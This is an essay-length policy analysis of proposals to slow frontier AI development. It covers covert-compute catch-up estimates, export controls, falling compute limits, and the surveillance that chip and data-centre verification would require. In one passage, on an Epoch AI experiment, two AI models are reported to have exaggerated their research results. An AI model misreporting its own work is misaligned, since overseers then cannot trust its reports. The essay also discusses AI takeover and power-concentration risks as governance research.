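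Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who wrote about AI-enabled coups, is sympathetic to the plan. But his response for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, quantifies the danger the extra chips would create if the deal broke down. By his reading of the scenario, total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times faster.

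If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, that progress would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than without the deal. By 2040 it would be about 600 times faster. Advances that would otherwise have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040.

Spreading power adds to this danger, because as more companies and countries reached the frontier, more of them could start such a sprint in secret, and each would be tempted to go first for fear of the others. A third power would also complicate the threat to destroy the data centres of whoever cheated. If Europe caught up, for example, it might have to put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to help stop a European project, and China and Europe could cheat together.

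Davidson also worries about how much Plan A would help China, which is now well behind the United States. China would nearly catch up in compute and could copy the published algorithms. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. If each side destroyed the other's data centres, they would be left with chips in storage, and the United States would have roughly ten times as many as China. But Davidson doubts that either side would do this, because they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

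If the deal failed and the data centres survived, China's industrial strength might help it win the race. Davidson thinks the likely result would be a single global dictator. He still calls this objection far from decisive, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

For now, he would prefer something like Plan A*, even though hidden projects could steal the better algorithms. Governments could always add chips later, but would find it very hard to scrap chips that their economies had come to depend on.

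### When slowing down concentrates power

Carlsmith is not very worried about the power of domestic regulators, because they are separate from the developers, who can keep competing under the regulators' rules. Rival countries would find that separation much harder to maintain. To judge whether a new American model was safe, an international body might need to know exactly how its developer built it. If some of the body's staff came from China, the US government would expect the secrets to reach Beijing, where a hidden project could use them.

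Governments could avoid this by publishing the secrets, as Plan A proposes, or by approving no new models at all. They could also merge their work into a single project, or let one dominant country set the rules. A single project might be more careful, since it would have less reason to race. But its leaders would control the only frontier AI, so nobody else could use an equally capable system to check or resist them. The slowdown would have given them exclusive access, which makes a coup easier.

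A country that slows down alone risks letting an authoritarian rival take the lead. Carlsmith says that in the extreme case the rival could gain permanent military and economic dominance, and he thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to acknowledge this trade-off. In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher expects the United States to lose the race to China if it only regulates and slows down. But he also warns that Americans may never be free again if they automate the army and the executive branch without strengthening the checks on both. He argues that those checks should be strong enough to survive the election of a would-be tyrant.

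Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In the November essay, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He would seek cooperation with China on safety and keep the export controls. He also runs a company that would lose a great deal of money in a pause, so he has a financial interest in opposing one.

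*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. The group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, even if it applied to every model improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

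Others have proposed that democracies win first and negotiate afterwards. In a 2024 essay that Carlsmith quotes, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own chip supply, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar proposal that year. Under his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal that included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

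An entente of democracies could impose a slowdown on everyone else, but only after racing to gain the same overwhelming advantage that people fear in the hands of a dictator. Voters in the member countries could still replace their leaders, unless those leaders had already used AI to escape the usual checks, but people in other countries would have no vote. Carlsmith is especially concerned about plans that rely on AI-powered military dominance, even by a democratic coalition.

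He calls it "quite unobvious" how some kinds of restraint would affect the concentration of power, since an unrestrained race could also let one company or country dominate the rest. His suggestions for limiting the danger include dividing oversight among independent bodies, giving the rules an expiry date and making decisions public. Buterin's soft pause comes close to the first two, with three separate signatories and a limit of one or two years. The draft treaty would make it illegal for any government to build the more capable AI that a lasting dictatorship might need, but it has no expiry date and leaves the main decisions to two governments. Plan A would make the most information public and create the most competitors. It would also keep chips under joint government control for about a decade, while AI became capable enough to replace soldiers and officials.

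## How much time compute controls buy, and why they must tighten

Slowing AI is worth a political risk only if the slowdown lasts long enough to be useful. Any controls will miss some chips, and better methods let people do more with the chips they have. A hidden project can therefore eventually train a model that once took far more compute. If that happens within a year or two, governments will have taken on dangerous powers and gained very little safety.

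### How soon a hidden project could catch up

A covert project is AI development that somebody hides from the parties enforcing a restriction. Suppose the leading companies stop training at today's level, and a covert project has a fraction f of the compute they used. The project catches up once the compute needed to reach that level has fallen to the same fraction of what it was. If the requirement halves every H months, the wait is:

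T = H × log2(1/f)

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The number of halvings a project has to wait for is the base-2 logarithm of the frontier's compute divided by its own. At the estimated rate, a project with 10 per cent of the frontier's compute needs 3.3 halvings, or 2.2 years, and one with 1 per cent needs 6.6 halvings, or 4.4 years. Carlsmith, who works through the same two cases, thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that its controls would work for at least a few years.

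Under the formula, inspectors who find half of the hidden chips delay the project by only eight months, because it needs just one more halving of the compute requirement. Underestimating the hidden chips by a factor of three makes the forecast wrong by only 13 months. The halving time, H, matters much more, because doubling it doubles the whole wait. If the formula is roughly right, governments gain more by slowing algorithmic progress than by searching harder for the last few chips.

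The eight-month figure describes past progress and is uncertain. Ho and colleagues compared 231 models by how well they predicted standard collections of English text. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which would put the wait for a project with 1 per cent of the compute between 2.8 and 7.8 years. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, and leaves out later techniques such as training models to reason at length before they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although these models cost much more to run.

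Newer figures are mostly higher, but they vary enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, which it takes from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on a study of how fast the price of a given test score has fallen. After allowing for cheaper hardware, that study attributed about a threefold gain a year to better algorithms, for models with public weights. Estimates this far apart are probably not measuring the same thing. The choice between them changes the wait from years to months:

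| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Wait with 10% of compute | Wait with 1.5% | Wait with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.0 years | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold (*From AGI to ASI*) | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold (high end, *The Closing Window*) | 2 months | 0.6 years | 1.0 years | 1.1 years |

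All these rates come from a period when companies were racing and buying more chips every year, and nobody has measured the rate during a pause.

### Why Plan A expects more than a decade

The formula gives a wait of about four years for a covert project with 1.5 per cent of existing compute, the share that Plan A's search would miss. *Introducing Plan A* puts the time at "somewhere north of a decade".

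Four years is the time needed to match the frontier as it stood on the day of the pause. Plan A's decade is instead the time needed to gain a decisive advantage over other countries by reaching an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at runaway speed. Plan A also lets legal AI keep improving, so a cheat that reached the old frontier would still be behind.

The assumptions differ too. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked why a covert project should need more than ten years for work that the leading companies would otherwise have finished in about one. An author replied that the project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them doing AI research. If progress were proportional to research compute, the covert project would take 200 years to do one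 year's work. The formula includes no such slowdown, because it assumes that methods keep improving at the old rate and that the covert project gets every improvement.

Whether a covert project would get those improvements depends on what others are allowed to discover and publish. Plan A's compulsory publication of algorithms would help such a project. According to a commenter, one of the authors has accepted that publication would not slow research enough by itself, and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithms by more than a factor of two, because officials would struggle to judge which of many small improvements mattered. A twofold slowdown would raise H to 16 months and the wait at 1.5 per cent to about eight years. After that wait, the covert project would still have to get from the old frontier to superintelligence.

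The hidden share of compute is also a guess. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. According to the post itself, the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain about them.

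### Do better methods need more compute?

Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments use chips. If algorithmic progress depends heavily on these experiments, a cap on compute would slow it as well as limit training runs, and the catch-up formula would underestimate how much time the controls gain.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much of the past improvement depended on scale. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The total was still below a factor of 100 after they added estimates for the improvements they couldn't test. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 over the same 11 years.

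Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that matter more in larger models. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind most modern language models. In the small experiments, transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger training budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of more than 300-fold. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data also helped more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Those gains total about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold for Ho and colleagues.

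They conclude that regulatory limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress. A method that works only at scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a project with few chips would have trouble recognising it. But their largest models had only 29 million weights, they extrapolated a long way from those results, and they did not study anything invented after 2023. A covert project also might not be small by their standards. One per cent of a 10^26-FLOP run is 10^24 FLOP, well above the 2023 budgets in their calculation, so a project of that size could still use the large-scale methods that others had already discovered.

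A covert project's progress also depends on whose methods it has. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that shared improvements had raised efficiency only 7.5-fold while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. An efficiency advantage that large would offset having only 1.6 per cent of a rival's compute. A covert team from one of the most efficient companies would therefore start far ahead of a team relying only on published research.

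Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built the dependence on experiments into a forecast. They write the rate at which algorithms improve as:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of current algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that percentage gains get harder to find as algorithms improve. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help. Under this equation, a project with a fixed stock of chips would keep making progress, but at a falling percentage rate.

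The value of λ could explain much of the gap between the catch-up formula and Plan A. If λ is 1, a project with half a per cent of the leaders' research compute takes 200 years to do one year of their work. If λ is one half, it takes about 14 years, which is close to Plan A's estimate. This is only an illustration, since the AI Futures Project uses its own model. If λ is close to zero, compute hardly matters and the project keeps pace with the leaders in finding new methods.

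Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. At 50 per cent reliability, time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

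A slower rise in compute could therefore delay AI by years even without a ban on training. But the forecast assumes that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, holds back progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out runaway software improvement. Their only experimental test used two families of models, and they don't consider it decisive.

### When AI does the research

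AI that could replace human researchers would make a covert project much more dangerous. Hiring is slow and hard to hide, whereas a project with a capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites evidence that staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown by about 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT appeared. A covert project could hardly recruit that fast, but it might expand its research workforce at that rate by using AI.

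Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from below 1 per cent in February. The exact share is doubtful because Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models, but the increase is very large.

An AI may be able to lead a piece of work without being able to come up with an important new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. The models had not seen the human method and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both exaggerated their results. This suggests that AI still needed human researchers for at least some important advances,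 though the test covered only one task and companies already have newer models.

If automation cut the halving time from eight months to four, a project with 1 per cent of the compute would catch up in 2.2 years instead of 4.4. But the AI systems doing the research would need chips to run on and to do experiments, so having only a small hidden stock would still slow them down. The size of this effect also depends on λ, and nobody knows its value for research done mostly by AI.

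*Additional research for Plan A* argues that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding. A cheater would then already have the AI researchers it needed on its hidden chips. This gives supporters of a slowdown a reason to start early.

### What export controls have done to Chinese AI

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of compute restrictions. Since October 2022, Chinese companies have had to develop AI with fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals. In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated from public rankings that Chinese generative models were about three to six months behind American ones.

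That is a short delay, but the Americans were also advancing. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute, which combines more chips, better chips and better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a lag of three to six months means a gap of roughly two- to threefold in effective compute. If the leaders had stopped, a rival that close would probably have caught up within a year. Export controls can therefore help one country stay ahead in a race, but they would do little to protect a pause the other country had not joined.

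Public rankings may also make the gap look too small, because they leave out models that companies keep to themselves.

Chinese companies seem to have been short of chips. IFP, a think tank that wants stricter controls, reports in *The H20 Problem* that the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek said his problem was chip bans, not money. Three Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, which are weaker than Nvidia's best chips, for over $16 billion. That was more than six times the number of chips in Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster, and enough to more than double China's stock of H20s. The size of the order shows how much demand the controls had left unmet and how many chips could still reach China legally.

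The shortage pushed companies to use their chips more efficiently. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan described Chinese laboratories relying on algorithmic and engineering improvements to keep up. He attributed their lack of compute partly to export controls, but also to weaker Chinese chips and much less capital. The efficiency improvements would also help a covert project, especially if companies published them. Nobody can say how many of these improvements engineers would have found without a shortage, since using chips efficiently saves money anyway.

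The effects of American policy have become harder to separate from those of China's own. Beijing has restricted imports of chips that Washington now allows, and FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that Beijing also planned to exclude them from its subsidies. Some of the shortage in 2026 therefore results from Beijing's choices rather than American controls.

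### What happens when a restriction ends

Even a well-enforced pause can leave an overhang of unused chips and methods. Suppose a two-year ban stopped large training runs while everything else continued. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would be a hundred times greater when the ban ended. At the rates in *From AGI to ASI*, more and better chips would contribute a factor of about 14, and better algorithms a factor of about 7. The first companies to resume training could make two years of progress in one step, with no chance to learn from the models in between.

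But a serious pause would also slow the build-up. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training, although they would still need many to serve customers. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, methods would also improve more slowly without large experiments. Governments could also raise the limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. None of this helps much if the agreement collapses, which is what worries Davidson.

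Limiting the supply of chips is a more reliable answer. One reader of Plan A proposed going much further than the plan does, by destroying many existing chips and the factories and machines that make them. The reader guessed that rebuilding the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement would not immediately restart the race. A Plan A author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world with hundreds of millions, would matter a great deal if hardly any others existed.

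The reader thought such a project would probably be discovered and bombed. Its chips might also wear out after about five years, with no factory to replace them. And even a very capable AI would find it hard to win power without a large computing and robot industry for it to take over. These answers are plausible, but they depend on good intelligence gathering and on how long carefully used chips last.

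A shortage of chips therefore reduces the overhang but makes each hidden chip matter more. Carlsmith considers overhangs a real drawback of slowing down, because society might not have adapted to progress that built up out of sight. The overhang is probably tolerable for a short pause with a gradual exit, but it is a much stronger objection to a long pause that could end suddenly while chip factories were still running.

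### A limit that has to keep falling

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP because they think anything larger could produce a dangerous model. If methods improve at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with half as much compute eight months later. To keep blocking such models, governments would have to halve the limit every eight months. After five years, or 7.5 halvings, the limit would be about 180 times lower, at roughly 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If methods instead became twice as efficient each year, the limit after five years would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and if they became six times as efficient each year, it would be about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

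As the limit fell, it would cover people whom the original rule did not. At the optimistic computing speed that Scher and colleagues assumed for their draft treaty, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 12,000 H100s for 100 days, which only large companies and governments can easily afford. A run of 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP needs about 64 H100s for the same time, and many university departments and small companies could rent those. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, could finish that run in about 13 months. After ten years the limit would be about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which the same 16 chips could reach in just over two days.

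If chips kept improving, the cost of crossing the line would fall even faster than the compute required. *From AGI to ASI* puts the long-run gain in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. Over five years, that gain and the 180-fold fall in compute would together cut the cost nearly 1,400-fold.

*The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. *Introducing Plan A* expects agreements between rivals to fail sooner, once academic-grade hardware is enough, because anyone could then hide a few scattered supercomputers. Alexander thinks there are cheap ways to slow the fall in hardware requirements, but that stopping it entirely could take measures that look authoritarian.

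These projections may be too steep if the most important improvements work only at large scale. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today might then never be trainable with 10^21, and governments could lower the limit more slowly. But a cap on chips might also speed up algorithmic progress by shifting competition into algorithms. Carlsmith notes that the United States and China could check each other's data centres but could not easily confirm that secret research had stopped. Each might then continue its own research for fear of falling behind, which would shorten the halving time and force the limit down faster.

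## How much surveillance and power enforcement requires

The lower the limit on the size of training runs, the more machines inspectors have to watch, and the more people those machines serve. What inspectors learn about those people depends on what the rule forbids. They can enforce that limit by knowing what the chips are doing, without knowing who is using them or why. But if a rule forbids particular uses, such as designing a virus, a person or a program has to read what users write.

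*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways of checking large projects, defined as those that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. An inspector has to establish that the jobs a data centre declares took place and obeyed the rules, that the chips did no undeclared work, and that the country has no hidden data centres. Someone who wants to cheat needs a gap in only one of these checks.

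### Finding the chips

A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is, but not what anyone does with it. The owners are mostly companies, since an H100 costs about $40,000. Governments could start a registry with ordinary paperwork. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander points out that the Trump administration went some way towards this in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling certain chips to China. The rules require chipmakers to check their customers' identities much as banks do, vouch for the physical security of the sites that will hold the chips, and have an outside laboratory confirm the chips' performance.

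Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules with the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and submit to inspections. He expects chip rules to annoy the industry and leave nearly everybody else alone. Under the medicine rules, though, every sale to a patient also goes into a database that any doctor in the state can read. A chip registry doesn't need that level of tracking while it covers only large data centres, but it would start to if falling limits extended it to small firms and university departments.

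*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to check that a chip is where its owner claims. Inspectors can visit in person, which could start immediately if owners let them in. Alternatively, the chip can prove its location remotely, which requires special hardware features. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Both methods reveal a data centre's location but nothing about its customers.

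Governments and chipmakers already disagree about building tracking and shutdown features into chips. In May 2025, American legislators proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including ways to track the chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegations, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. By December, Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

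A government can track chips without being able to switch them off, but Plan A would provide for both. According to Alexander, its chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time, with cruder kill switches until the software was ready. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats changes to chip design as a possible way to both monitor and control AI. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any device that both checks compliance and enforces it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. A single stolen key would then be useless, which answers part of Reber's objection. But a flaw in the mechanism might still let someone disable much of the world's computing.

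Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips and see how they are connected. They learn little about customers unless they can also read the machines' memory. Employees have more to lose, because Baker and colleagues would supplement the technical checks with interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence work. These methods have long-standing precedents and need little new technology. Their success would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Better lie detectors might help interviewers, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

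### Checking what the chips are doing

Power meters give inspectors a rough picture of the work inside a data centre. The operator declares its jobs, and the inspectors estimate how much computing those jobs should take and compare it with the total that the meters imply. A large difference suggests undeclared work. The readings cover whole groups of machines, so they reveal almost nothing about any one person's use. But Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, such as predicting how much power an honest operator's job should draw, and somebody would still have to manufacture and install suitable sensors.

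Another method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips, which hampers training far more than inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from inference. An inspector examines only metadata about the communication, not the messages themselves. Amodo Design, a hardware firm, built a prototype in 2026. Of the methods that involve monitoring inside a working data centre, this one probably intrudes least on users' privacy.

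A network tap copies the data itself. Inspectors can take a sample of the copied traffic and rerun the work on a separate computer. If the declared program turns the same inputs into the same outputs, the chips probably did what their owner said. This check distinguishes training from inference much more reliably than a power meter does, but the sample may contain whatever users typed. Baker and colleagues think taps could in principle expose even small uses of a frontier model, which would make them more powerful than a rule about large training runs requires.

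Network taps can be inexpensive. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of what the data centre cost to build. Optical taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would cost perhaps 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and would probably have to record only random samples.

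How much privacy users lose depends on who can read those samples. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing them in a small computing centre that both governments have helped to secure. Large amounts of data could go in, but only a tiny amount, such as a pass or a fail, could come out. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even when encrypted.

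Chips can provide some of this protection through a feature called Confidential Computing. Several parties supply encrypted data, and the hardware makes it available only to a program they have all examined. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to test models without exposing them. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could hack the current versions.

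None of this is ready for use between hostile governments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware and setting up a data centre that all sides had checked. The effort so far has been modest. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, Amodo divided the engineering for Plan A's approach into 17 pieces of work and graded only four as active. Most of the others had not started or were not on track.

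The most intrusive method, judging the content of what people ask and what the AI answers, is also the most mature, because companies already do it. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned his account months earlier over troubling posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the authorities, but the company's leaders decided not to. Alexander mentions the case to show that AI users are already under surveillance. A government rule could make reporting a user a legal duty instead of a company's choice.

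The rules could also change after the equipment was in place. Baker and colleagues note that much of the machinery for checking compliance would be the same whatever the rule. Their examples include safety tests, limits on military models, and a requirement that widely used AI promote norms such as truthfulness and individual rights. An authoritarian government could use similar equipment to check that every model promoted the government's own norms.

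### Can governments police chips like uranium?

The "Draconian measures" essay argues that governments can't control AI chips the way they control uranium. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can make sure it goes to a power station and stays there without knowing how people use the electricity. AI chips have a vast number of uses. The essay's author spent months looking for a technical way to block only the excessively risky ones while preserving other users' privacy and freedom, and concluded that there probably was none.

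For limits on training, the claim about privacy is too strong. Registries, location checks, power meters and slow connections let inspectors treat a data centre somewhat like a power station. They can establish that its chips are serving customers without finding out what the customers want. Alexander argues that phones and laptops could stay outside the rules too, since by Plan A's estimate it would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world, linked together, to train one frontier model. (If production of consumer devices approached twice today's level, Plan A would tax them or have manufacturers redesign their chips.)

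The argument about freedom is harder to answer. A limit on training also stops large models that would have been harmless, unless officials grant exceptions, which requires them to examine what each developer wants to do. But the people affected are developers, who are far fewer than users.

The essay is right so far about rules on how people use AI. Checking content requires processing it. Secure hardware might prevent any person from reading the content, but users would have to trust hardware that engineers have not yet built or properly tested. Most of these designs protect companies and states against foreign inspectors, but they would not stop a government from ordering a domestic company to hand over its users' data.

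The comparison with uranium will also get weaker once AI systems can do much of the research that produces better AI, because governments will then have a reason to find out what customers are asking the models to do. The comparison is therefore reasonable for rules that only limit large training runs, but poor for rules that also have to stop research done by AI.

### Watching researchers

Governments would have to enforce the draft treaty's research ban by watching people. Baker and colleagues chose to account for compute partly because algorithms take up so little physical space that tracking them would be more intrusive.

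Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the research restrictions, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The treaty would allow medium-sized training runs, but inspectors would check that they used only approved methods, perhaps from a fixed list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

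This surveillance would be on a far smaller scale than Bostrom's freedom tags, which would cover everybody. But most of the people watched would be scientists not suspected of any crime, and officials would need to know what they were working on and with whom. The treaty's limits on publishing and teaching would also affect journals and students. A government could use the same interviews and informants to keep track of its critics. This risk is especially serious because the researchers who understand AI best are also the most likely to notice if a government misuses it.

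AI-run research would make such a ban harder to enforce, since anyone could ask a capable model to develop the forbidden ideas. To prevent this, Plan A would make publicly released AI systems deliberately bad at AI research. This would require testing models before release, but not monitoring each user. Researchers could also keep discussing their work, since Plan A would ban only the training practices that regulators considered dangerous.

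### What Plan A would let governments see

The critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that Plan A would create a remarkable means of surveillance, because optical taps would give governments physical access to the unencrypted traffic of nearly all AI systems. An optical tap splits the light in a glass fibre so that a recorder receives a copy of the signal while the original continues. In the scenario, people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. The critique compares the taps to giving the government access to every file on everybody's computer.

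Plan A promises some privacy through zero data retention, which means an AI company stores neither a user's questions nor the model's answers. But according to the critic, no more than 100,000 H100s' worth of compute worldwide could run consumer services this way, and only with comparatively weak models. Up to 100 million H100s' worth would come with a probabilistic version of the promise, and up to 100 billion with none. If all three categories reached their limits, full zero retention would cover about a millionth of the total. With the 200 million H100s' worth that the AI Futures Project expects worldwide at the start of 2029, it would cover at most 0.05 per cent.

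Plan A's supporters give a more reassuring description. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the interview with Daniel Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), contrasts the transparency of research with the privacy of data centres that serve customers. Alexander says the plan calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. The two sides may differ partly because they are counting different things. The critic's figures are shares of compute, and private conversations might use little of it if AI does most of the work. But the rest would handle the affairs of companies, newspapers and political parties, which a government might find more useful than private chats.

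After 2030, the United States and China would ban companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom but argues that it isn't surveillance, because nobody would search people's computers for old models. He adds that companies might stop giving away their best models anyway, because a leading model might cost $10 billion to train in 2030, compared with more than $100 million for the leading open-weight models of 2026.

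The critic replies that the ban would leave people who want privacy with no alternative. A medium-sized company can now run an open-weight model on its own servers, and a consumer can pay for a service that specialises in privacy. Few people do either, but the critic argues that, as with encryption, having the option protects more people than those who regularly use it. If plenty of ordinary people encrypt their messages, the government can't treat encryption as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes under threat can start using it.

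Some readers doubted that Plan A would make much difference, because the American government can already obtain conversations with commercial models. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* makes a similar argument. But the government normally has to ask the company for stored records and give a reason. One commenter noted that officials without a good reason would have to lie to get the records, whereas a tap would give them direct access. A company can also challenge a demand in court or warn the public, and direct access would remove that obstacle.

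Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under every other path the project had considered except Plan S, because Plan A would spread frontier AI more widely and let the public see more of it. He also wrote that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of AI use under zero retention.

If Plan A can do without most of the stored conversations, there is little reason to keep so many of them in the design. Dropping the open-weights ban would be riskier. One commenter expected terrorists to use open models to engineer pandemics. Someone replying agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that better defences against disease might prevent the worst outcomes. A more private version of Plan A is therefore possible, but it would reduce the danger from governments by accepting more danger from small groups.

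Kokotajlo's comparison with other paths also leaves out milder controls. A government that limited only the largest training runs, and checked them with power meters and slow connections, would have no access to users' conversations, but it would also be less sure that nobody was cheating. With current technology, protecting users' privacy usually leaves inspectors with weaker evidence.

### Bargaining under threat

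The critic's other main complaint is that Plan A is only "half of a deal", because it explains how governments would find chips and threaten each other's data centres but barely explains how they would agree on what to forbid. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider this acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a mutual ban. Plan A generally expects governments to ban what most countries think unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

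Countries usually make agreements so that they don't have to settle every dispute by a trial of strength. The critic gives the example of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has a formal procedure for trade disputes. The example also shows how much such a procedure depends on the support of powerful countries. In December 2019 the WTO lost the ability to hear appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

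Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks research transparency and the threat to data centres would be a large improvement even if governments had to muddle through everything else. In the interview, he compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials constantly discussed how to win although their countries did not trust each other. But that cooperation relied on a common enemy and did not last long after the enemy was defeated. The United States and China would need to keep fearing AI more than each other for about a decade.

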